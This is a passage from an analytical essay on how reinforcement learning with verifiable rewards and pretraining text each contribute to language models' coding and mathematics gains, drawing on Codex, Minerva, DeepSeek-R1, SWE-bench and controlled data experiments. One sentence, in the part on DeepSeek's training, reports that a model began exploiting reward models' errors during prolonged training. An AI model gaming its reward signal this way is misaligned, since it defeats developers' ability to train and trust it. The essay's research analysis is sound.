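They prove that a model trained on the filtered data becomes perfectly accurate if e is below this threshold and perfectly wrong if e is above it. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 90%, so an imperfect verifier can be good enough.

On hard problems, though, a verifier has to be nearly perfect. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones keeps, on average, 0.9 right answers and about 100 wrong ones from every 1,000 attempts. For most of the answers it keeps to be right, it would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong answers. This supports the verification account, because it gives a reason why proof checkers, which almost never misjudge whether a proof is valid, might improve a model much more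 than human ratings do.

The exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to real training. The theorem assumes unlimited data, linear classifiers, independent verdicts and only two possible answers to each question. With two possible answers, all wrong answers to a question are the same, so they outnumber the right answer whenever most answers are wrong. Wrong programs usually differ, which may make their errors less harmful. But if a test suite misses a particular bug, the wrong programs that pass will tend to share it.

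Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, allow for a verifier with a consistent bias. They use linear regression to estimate some unknown numbers, and the verifier rejects data too far from its own guess. Filtering can improve the estimate at first by removing random error. But over many rounds the estimate converges on the verifier's guess, however strict the filter. If the guess is wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

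A good verifier can also replace a lot of data. In one experiment, an image model started from 500 handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by the verifier. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. This worked because the verifier already contained knowledge about what digits look like. A test suite likewise contains whatever its author knew about how the program should behave.

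### Climbing from easy problems to hard ones

So far p has been a fixed property of the base model, but training can raise it, even on problems the model has never solved. The model that gets each decision right half the time has a one-in-a-million chance on a 20-decision problem, but it passes a three-decision problem one time in eight. If it practises on short problems until it passes 90% of them, it must get about 96.5% of the individual decisions right. If that reliability carries over to longer problems, it will pass the 20-decision problem about half the time.

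In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer that has to carry out a chain of operations and is rewarded only if the final result is right. If it trains only on chains beyond a critical length, the learning signal is exponentially weak at the start. Imitating worked solutions avoids this problem because they show every intermediate step. Reinforcement learning can also overcome it if the training set mixes short and long chains. The model learns the short chains first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable, and so on, without anyone having to put the problems in order.

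Progress is steady if each difficulty level is only a modest multiple of the length of the one before. If the jumps are large, training stalls for long periods and then improves abruptly. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. With large jumps, some of the harder levels improved only after a long delay, and others stayed stuck.

The proof assumes that the model can already perform each individual operation. It shows how a verifier can teach a model to combine skills, but not where a missing skill would come from. Someone also has to supply the intermediate problems. A program can generate multiplication problems of every length, and people have written mathematics problems for every level from primary school to the olympiad. But for an unsolved research question, there may be no suitable problems that are only slightly easier.

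Developers can sometimes make an intermediate problem by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution. If a solution takes 20 decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, giving it the first 15 lets it succeed once in 32 attempts on average. But developers need a correct solution to do this, and it often has to come from a person when the model can't yet solve the problem.

The training method can also limit how much a model improves. Many versions of reinforcement learning penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0 and a penalty of strength β, training can multiply the odds of success by at most e^(1/β). If that factor is 1,000, the probability of success, p, can rise from 0.001 to 0.5, but only from 0.00001 to 0.01. Resetting the reference to the improved model lets the developer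 apply the factor again, so p can then rise from 0.01 to 0.91. ProRL, a training recipe that Wu and colleagues examine, periodically resets the reference in this way. These figures are upper limits, because the model must produce some successes before training can reinforce them.

Learning to solve easy problems can also make a model lose methods it needs for harder ones. Kim notes that the reinforcement-learning objective requires a model to give high probability only to some correct solutions, so it can drop the others without penalty. If a dropped method was clumsy on short problems but the only one that worked on long ones, the model would stop improving when it reached the long ones. Experimental results are mixed on how often training narrows a model like this. Wu and colleagues mostly find narrowing, while the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning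 with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites cases in which long training broadened what a model could solve, depending heavily on what the base model already covered.

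## Coding and mathematics before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers

If a verifier mostly strengthens what a model already gets right some of the time, it matters how good models were at programming and mathematics before laboratories trained them against verifiers. The dividing line in the public record is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, but it is approximate because laboratories keep much of their training secret and some earlier models used tests in smaller ways. Models from 2021 to early 2024 still learned most of what they knew from text, so their scores show roughly how well a model can do when trained on text alone.

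### Programming learned from text

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected 159 GB of Python from 54 million GitHub repositories. To test the model, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many public ones. Each problem describes a Python function, and the model's code counts as correct if it passes a handful of tests.

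With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved 0%, GPT-J solved 11.4% and Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J was an open model whose training text was 8% GitHub code. Differences in size can't explain the ranking, because a GPT model with the same 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as Codex solved nothing, and a Codex with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J with 6 billion. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 made training faster but gave no better final results than training on code from scratch. The ability therefore seems to have come from the code and owed little to the English text GPT-3 was trained on.

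Chen and colleagues also trained a model to do the reverse task of reading a function and describing what it does. No test suite can score a description, so they graded ten answers per problem by hand. This model was right 20.3% of the time, against 32.2% for a comparable model that wrote functions. Both had learned by imitation from the same set of problems, and performance was only moderately worse on the task that was hard to check. The researchers suspected that the descriptions in their data were worse than the code, which might explain some of the gap.

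Codex did much worse when a problem combined several steps. Chen and colleagues chained simple operations, such as converting a text to lowercase and then removing every third character, and found that each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. This exponential decline makes long problems very hard to learn from checked attempts, because so few attempts pass.

In 2021, verifiers were used mainly when the model was answering. When Codex wrote 100 programs for each HumanEval problem, at least one passed the tests on about 70% of problems. Identifying that program required the benchmark's own tests, which a user wouldn't have. A fairer trial used APPS, a set of harder problems that each come with three worked examples. On the introductory problems, Codex's success rate with a single attempt was about 4%. When the researchers sampled 1,000 programs per problem and kept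 only those that got the three examples right, a program drawn from those kept was correct on about 23% of problems. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so all of the gain came from selection.

Chen and colleagues also used tests in training one variant, Codex-S, but only to select problems. They gathered some 50,000 problems from programming contests and open-source projects, had Codex try each one 100 times, and discarded those for which no attempt passed the tests. They then trained the model to imitate the existing human-written reference solutions, and its HumanEval score rose to 37.7%.

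In March 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training data, so outsiders can't relate these scores to the amount of code in it or rule out that some of that code was filtered using tests. The only reinforcement learning OpenAI reported used human ratings.

GPT-4 was still poor at problems that need a long chain of reasoning. On LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants. Contest problems come with tests and had been on the web for years, so plentiful text and an available verifier had not been enough. Training against the verifier was still missing, at least in public.

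### Mathematics learned from text

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, used roughly the same approach for mathematics that had produced Codex for code. They took PaLM, a general language model from Google, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, preserving the formulas when they cleaned the pages. The resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6% of MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, higher than the original PaLM with 540 billion.

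This training used no verifier. The score rose to 50.3% when Lewkowycz and colleagues had the largest model answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer, which also required no checking. So in 2022 a model trained on text alone could solve about half of a set of problems that most adults would find difficult.

Minerva's gain could in principle have come from the extra training itself, regardless of subject. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *DeepSeekMath*. They further trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different text and measured each copy on MATH.

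| Further training | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 400 billion tokens of general text | 3.2% |
| 400 billion tokens of code | 3.6% |
| 150 billion tokens of mathematics | 13.1% |
| 400 billion of general text, then 150 billion of mathematics | 14.4% |
| 400 billion of code, then 150 billion of mathematics | 15.3% |

Training on a large amount of general text barely changed the score, while training on a smaller amount of mathematics raised it by ten points. Starting with code instead of general text added less than one point.

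The choice of mathematical text mattered too. In another comparison, Shao and colleagues trained the same small model for 150 billion tokens on each of several collections, repeating the smaller ones as needed. A collection that consisted mostly of research papers left the score on MATH at 3.3%. A collection of ordinary mathematical web pages, only about 50% larger, raised it to 8.9%. Research papers may be a bad source for learning to solve school competition problems.

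DeepSeekMath describes a collection of mathematical web pages that outperformed the others tested as training data. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical pages, ran it over 40 billion web pages, looked at which sites it had found, added pages it had missed to its training examples, and repeated the process. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on this text, along with code and some other material, scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly above a Minerva model 77 times its size. This is strong, though limited, evidence for the data explanation, because better selection of text in 2024 achieved what had taken a far larger model in 2022.

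Shao and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, which raised its score to 46.8%, and applied reinforcement learning, which raised it to 51.7%. The rewards came from a trained reward model, so this was not yet strictly RLVR. At that stage, reinforcement learning contributed about five points of the score, and text and worked examples accounted for the rest.

AI progress was also uneven before the change in training. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score on an advanced school calculus exam rose from 1 to 4 out of 5, and the score on the chemistry exam rose from 2 to 4. The scores on the two English exams in the same series stayed at 2, and the writing score on a graduate admissions test stayed at 4 out of 6. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, since the base model did as well on multiple-choice questions as the finished one. If that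 is right, checkable subjects were improving faster than writing before any reported use of RLVR, even though text about literature is not scarce. Neither verification cost nor data abundance easily explains this. The scales are coarse, though, and the score on the bar exam, which also includes essays, rose from around the 10th percentile to around the 90th.

### One base model, before and after

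OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such models are usually tested on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, whose 15 problems each have a single number as the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) quotes official results for the December 2024 version of o1, which solved 79.2% of the 2024 contest's problems. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without this training, solved 9.3%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 was rated 2061 and GPT-4o 759. But the two models may differ in many ways besides the reinforcement learning, including their pretraining.

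DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a cleaner comparison in January 2025, and *Nature* published it that September. Guo and colleagues applied RLVR directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the required answer format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million checked attempts. It produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

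Better pretraining can't explain this gain, because the pretraining was the same before and after. But the gain, like the step from 30 to 80 in the invented four-model experiment, includes the interaction between text and verifier. Guo and colleagues say that the base model was trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and that this let it produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to select from.

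Guo and colleagues had less success with weaker starting models. Two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer. But Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, did improve under similar training. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained version. Mathematical text may have made the difference, but Guo and colleagues don't say enough about the other 7-billion-parameter model to be sure.

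During training, R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and its score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length late in the run. Part of its gain therefore came from using more computation to answer each problem. But extra computation isn't a substitute for the training. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

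Contamination is a more serious worry, because the base model's training text ran to July 2024, months after the 2024 contest. The researchers removed texts that shared a run of ten tokens with a test problem, but they concede that paraphrases could have remained. The 2025 contest is a better test because it took place after they had trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1. On average, DeepSeek-R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems, o1 solved 12.0 and GPT-4o solved 2.0. Memorised problems can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 solved so many more than GPT-4o.

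The results in programming were less even. The table compares three models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 had conventional post-training, which included some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had only RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1 had RLVR plus rounds of imitation learning and training with a reward model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
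| Codeforces rating (contest programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest-style programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero was far better than V3 at contest problems but hardly better at repairing real software. Guo and colleagues explain that tests for software repair take a long time to run, so they hadn't applied reinforcement learning to it on a large scale. Both tasks involve programming and have tests, and the base model was the same, yet progress was fast where each check was quick. This fits Wei's condition that a check should take seconds. But repairs are also longer and messier than contest problems, so test speed may not be the whole reason.

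The last row supports the data explanation. R1-Zero did badly at editing code, and the biggest later improvement came from adding examples of software engineering and general writing to the material that the model imitates. That step raised the code-editing score from 25.6% to 44.8%, but the Codeforces rating only from 1687 to 1746. Within this training pipeline, imitation contributed most to code editing, while reinforcement learning with verifiers contributed most to competitive programming.

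DeepSeek's choice of training problems shows the same dependence on easy checks. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics set because their correctness is hard to determine. For general tasks such as writing, the researchers used reward models only in the final 400 steps of training because, with longer use, the model started to exploit the reward models' errors. The exact checks remained reliable for more than 10,000 steps.

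### More pretraining, without the practice

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It had more pretraining than GPT-4o but none of the reasoning training that produced o1. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems and o3-mini solved 87.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% and o3-mini scored 61.0%.

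GPT-4.5 nonetheless scored roughly four times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, so larger-scale pretraining was still improving results, though it was much less effective for contest mathematics than reinforcement learning with verifiers. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the order was reversed, with GPT-4.5 completing 32.6% and o3-mini 10.8%. Those jobs are also scored automatically, so being able to check a task automatically didn't guarantee an advantage for the model trained with such checks. Perhaps o3-mini's reinforcement learning had included nothing similar, or such jobs depend more on broad knowledge, which a small model has less of.

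### SWE-bench and Epoch's index

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in October 2023. Each task starts with a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and the model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of the problems. By early 2026, leading models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had screened, leaving little room for higher scores.

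Much of this improvement came early, so verifiers may explain less of it than they seem to. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the Verified set, slightly more than o1 at 48.9%. Anthropic didn't present that model as a reasoning model, although the company may have used tests in training without saying so. The benchmark also became easier when its problems were screened and when models got better software for searching and editing files. Such differences in set-up can change scores a lot. Guo and colleagues give GPT-4o 38.8% on the Verified set, while OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 gives it 30.7%.

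The benchmark is also less reliable at the top of its scale. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These defects are too small to explain the rise from 2% to about 50%, but they mean that small differences near the top are not very informative.

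Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, though the estimated change comes five months before o1's release. Laboratories use new methods internally before they release them, and the date of a change in a noisy trend is uncertain, so the gap is only weak evidence against a link. But because the index pools many subjects, it can't show whether the checkable ones drove the change.

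### What else changed in the same years

The experiments with Minerva and DeepSeekMath provide good evidence that text set the starting level, and R1-Zero provides good evidence that verifiers produced the later acceleration. This sequence does not explain the whole rise between 2021 and 2026, because the base models were changing too. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME before any reinforcement learning, already more than the finished GPT-4o. Developers had also begun to give mathematics and code extra weight in mid-training, and they were spending much more on computing at every stage.

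Answers written by models were also getting into the training text. Guo and colleagues trained their base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but they noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A base model might therefore have learned reasoning habits from the output of a model trained with a verifier. The experiment on Qwen2-Math was partly a check on this, since that model came out in August 2024, a month before o1. Its improvement indicates that RLVR can work on a base model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output. The experiment doesn't show how much such text helped later models.

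Smaller models trained only by imitation may still owe a lot to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Guo and colleagues applied large-scale RLVR to a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, which then scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same kind of model scored 72.6% when they instead trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model learned from text, as Codex had learned from GitHub, but that text existed only because DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had been trained against a verifier.

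Crediting verifiers with the acceleration in mathematics would also require knowing how much less models improved over the same years in a subject with similar amounts of text and spending but no verifier.

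## Experiments that change what the model has read

Researchers can't use past test scores to separate the effects of text, verifiers and spending, but they can do so by training several models that differ only in the text they learn from. Some experiments stop there and measure the effect of text without a verifier. Others then train every model against the same verifier to measure how much the verifier's effect depends on the text.

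### Taking out code or mathematics

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains, including web pages, books, code and mathematics. They trained models from scratch on the full mixture, on the mixture without code and on the mixture without mathematics. When they removed a domain, they enlarged the others in proportion so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

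Their main model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. They repeated the comparison with two smaller versions of this model and two ordinary networks. The table gives the share of problems the ordinary networks solved.

| Parameters | Text removed | HumanEval (short programs) | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
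| 1 billion | None | 24.4% | 27.0% | 22.8% |
| 1 billion | Code | 2.4% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| 1 billion | Mathematics | 9.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 billion | None | 48.8% | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| 5 billion | Code | 25.0% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| 5 billion | Mathematics | 49.4% | 44.3% | 11.6% |

Without mathematical text in its training data, the larger model lost more than two thirds of its score on competition problems, and without code it lost about half its score on short programs. None of these models was trained with a verifier. The researchers removed only standalone programs and kept pages that mix code with explanation, so removing all code would probably have reduced the programming score further. Some of the mathematical text was synthetic, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human-written text.

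Removing code from the training data raised the score on competition mathematics in every model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed training budget, since a model trained without code can train on more of everything else, including mathematics. The result fits DeepSeekMath, where extra code barely helped with mathematics. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that code does the most harm on the hardest mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the main model did 47% worse with code than without it, but the other four models all did better with it.

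The models were also lightly trained. The researchers describe training runs of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each. Covering 10 trillion tokens in that many steps would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens, many times the usual length. The models therefore almost certainly trained on a small sample of the corpus, and more training might have widened or narrowed the gaps.

### Better text from the same pages

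Zhao and colleagues also varied the kind of mathematical text while keeping the amount fixed. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to select mathematical passages laid out like a program, with explicit subgoals and one step per line. When these passages replaced part of the other mathematics, the model's score on competition problems rose by 23% (in relative terms), its score on school word problems fell by 6%, and its programming hardly changed. The selected passages were long and showed their intermediate steps, much like what models learn to write in reinforcement learning. Models may therefore be able to learn from well-chosen text some of what they learn from training with a verifier.

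A larger effect came from repairing web pages. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, note that the usual tools for extracting text from the web often drop or garble equations. They fetched the original pages listed in earlier mathematics collections and converted them with a text-only browser that keeps the layout. A language model then removed menus and rewrote all the formulas in one notation. Filtering left 133 billion tokens.

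The comparison of collections started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens. Each run trained it on 300 billion more, with a different collection making up 30% of the mixture.

| Collection | Size in tokens | Score on MATH after further training |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 264 billion | 31.6% |
| FineMath-3+ | 34 billion | 34.6% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133 billion | 44.2% |

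Thirty per cent of 300 billion tokens is 90 billion, so the run with FineMath went through its collection between two and three times, and the repetition may have lowered its score. MegaMath-Web was large enough to avoid this problem. It was twice the size of the new collection and included many of the same pages, but the model trained on it scored 12.6 points lower. Programming scores also improved, apparently because the new method kept the code on the pages intact. Scores on school word problems, which need few formulas, hardly changed.

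The language model that cleaned the pages also corrected small errors, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge and not only from the restored equations. Either way, the result complicates measuring pretraining exposure by counting tokens. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues estimate that mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of this text. If mathematics counts as a data-rich domain, that is partly because developers have put so much work into finding and repairing mathematical text.

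### The same practice after different text

None of these models was then trained against a verifier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports the most informative experiment on that kind of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled everything their models trained on. A program wrote all the text, which consisted of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, and it could set the number of operations in a problem separately from the story. For example, "A zoo has four lions and twice as many elephants; how many animals is that?" takes two operations, and so does the same problem about teachers in a school.

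The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 10 billion tokens each. They then used reinforcement learning to train them further on about 200,000 problems. In tests, they marked a solution correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

In the experiment on exposure, the pretraining text had zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations and varying amounts of only the shortest school problems. The practice problems that followed were half about the zoo and half about the school. Two follow-up experiments varied the share of school problems in practice. The table combines results from all three experiments.

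| School problems in pretraining | School problems in practice | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Success even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0 to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, all lengths | None | Substantial transfer |

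Models with little or no exposure did not improve after practice on 100,000 school problems with a flawless check. Their reward stayed flat, as expected if nearly every attempt failed and left nothing to reinforce. With 1% exposure, the same practice taught the model to solve school problems ten times as long as any it had seen worked out. A model with the same 1% exposure but almost no school problems in its practice stayed poor at them, so exposure did little by itself. Most of the gain came from the interaction between exposure and practice, even more than in the invented example of four models, where text alone brought the score to 30.

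How much text a model needs evidently depends on what the text contains, so 1% is not a general threshold. In the last row of the table, 0.1% was enough, even though the model practised only on zoo problems. This was because the few school problems in the pretraining text came in all lengths, so they included long chains of reasoning about schools.

### The edge of competence

The same researchers also asked which problems are worth practising on. This time the pretraining text had problems with 2 to 10 operations and all the stories. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 or more.

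Practice of any kind made the model more reliable on problems of 2 to 10 operations, but pass@128 was already near its maximum and didn't rise. On longer problems, the gains depended on which problems the model practised. Practice on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, and it also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not practised. When the model practised on problems of 17 to 20 operations, or of 10 or fewer, the rewards soon levelled off. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

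This experiment may settle part of an older dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers who found only greater consistency had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which base models know well from pretraining, while those who found new abilities had mostly tested artificial tasks with little coverage in pretraining. The experiment produced both results, on problems of different lengths.

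The share of difficult problems in the text also matters. When the researchers varied the share of the longest problems in pretraining, a larger share always led to a better final model. But reinforcement learning helped most at an intermediate share of about 20%, where it added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The model had too little to build on when the share was lower, and less left to learn when it was higher. A domain where verifiers produce very large gains may therefore be one with a moderate amount of text, which makes it harder to rank domains by verification cost or data abundance.

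Finally, the researchers compared practice with reading, using equal amounts of computation. A practice problem takes much more computation than its length suggests, because the model writes six attempts and a second copy of it scores them. By their formula, one problem takes as much computation as reading 5/3 × 6 × 2,048 tokens of text, or about 20,000. They devoted all the computation to worked solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations for some models, to practice on similar problems for others, and to a mixture for the rest.

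On problems of 11 to 14 operations, models trained with most or all of the budget on worked solutions did better than those trained mostly through practice. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, for which no model had any worked solutions, the models trained mostly through practice did better, though the best of them had usually been trained on some solutions first. Text was therefore the more efficient use of the budget where somebody (here, a program) could write the solutions, while practice with a verifier was more useful on problems the solutions didn't cover.

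### Chess and a made-up grammar

Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed the content of the text, whereas Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) changed its amount in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games from the site Lichess, with no ordinary language. They then trained the models to imitate examples of considering several continuations before moving, and trained them on puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

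The researchers ran this practice from 36 starting points, with models of four sizes pretrained for different lengths of time. They summarise the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference value of C. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves. N is the number of parameters in the model, and T is the number of tokens of human games. The function f gives R at C₀, and g gives the slope, which is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds to R.

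Both depended on pretraining. The lower a model's loss, the better it played after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the reference amount. The slope rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The rank correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these models had hundreds of times as much pretraining as others, and nearly any measure of skill would put them in a similar order. The slope is more interesting, because models with more text also improved faster against the same verifier, which suggests that text affects more than the starting level.

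Shen and colleagues caution that the formula applies only while scores are well below their ceiling, and it covers only single attempts. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped, and more human games often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also made the model more confident in wrong moves that it already favoured, which may explain why it helped so little.

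To test whether this holds outside chess, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model mostly on the Nemotron mathematics collection. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining, between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same practice on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again reached a higher level and improved faster.

A third controlled experiment suggests that the order of the material in the text can matter as much as the amount. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a grammar of letters whose rules replace one letter with a short string, or the string with the letter. If a rule links b with dff, for example, a model may shorten dff to b. Their models first learned from long random sequences of these steps, and then had to reduce a string to a single letter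 in an answer of at most 256 tokens. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit, so a model could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

On the two hardest of five levels, the base model failed every problem in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts, although this training used only the three easier levels. The researchers knew every rule, so they could see how it did this. The model first became better at single steps, and much later began to merge several into one. For instance, it would replace bae directly with a, although the rules require replacing ae with c and then bc with a. The pretraining text contained no such merged steps.

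Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining text. The model later found many shortcuts when shortening steps tended to follow one another in the text, and far fewer when the text had just as many shortening steps but mixed them more thoroughly with lengthening ones. The base model therefore needed to have seen short runs of progress towards a simpler string, even though none was a solution. Human mathematics has plenty of such runs because people write out derivations.

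The researchers repeated the central test with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it single steps. Before practice, it rarely solved any of the circuits that were too long for single steps, even in 1,024 attempts at each. After practice, it solved between 4 and 27 of 40, depending on difficulty, within 16 attempts at each. It also correctly used one kind of shortcut that nobody had shown it and that the practice problems hadn't required.

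### Six domains with automatic scoring

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, worked with larger models whose pretraining they couldn't control. They compiled Guru, a set of 92,000 automatically scored problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model has to work out what a short program does without running it. A small trained model scored the science answers against a reference, so scoring in that domain was somewhat less exact.

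For the main comparison, the researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain, and tested every copy on all six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the model had been trained on a different domain, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose appreciably only when it had been trained on that domain. The pattern was similar at both sizes.

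The researchers suppose that this reflects exposure. They suggest that Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any practice in reasoning drew out that knowledge, but that it had learned less about the other domains and needed to learn something new. This fits the experiments with controlled text and a finding that even meaningless rewards can improve a Qwen model's mathematics. The researchers offer it as a hypothesis, however, and didn't measure how much text on each domain Qwen had trained on. Outsiders can't easily measure this either, because the text isn't public.

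The paper's own results suggest a rival explanation, that the tests differed in difficulty. In mathematics, practice in other domains improved scores on the easier tests much more than on the harder AIME. In code, it helped more with simple functions than with contest problems. The tests with the lowest starting scores, which were in logic and simulation, gained almost nothing. If those two domains had harder tests, exposure may not be needed to explain the result.

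Simulation is also a puzzle for the exposure hypothesis, because its problems use ordinary Python, and Qwen must have seen an enormous amount of it. A plausible explanation is that programmers publish programs but seldom write down, line by line, what a program does as it runs. This agrees with the finding about runs of steps in the invented grammar. But the hypothesis explains little if one can always define exposure narrowly enough to fit the result. A better test would compare domains with equal starting scores and measured amounts of text.

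The pattern of transfer depends on which problems researchers train the model on. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary mathematics problems with harder ones, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on simple programs fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

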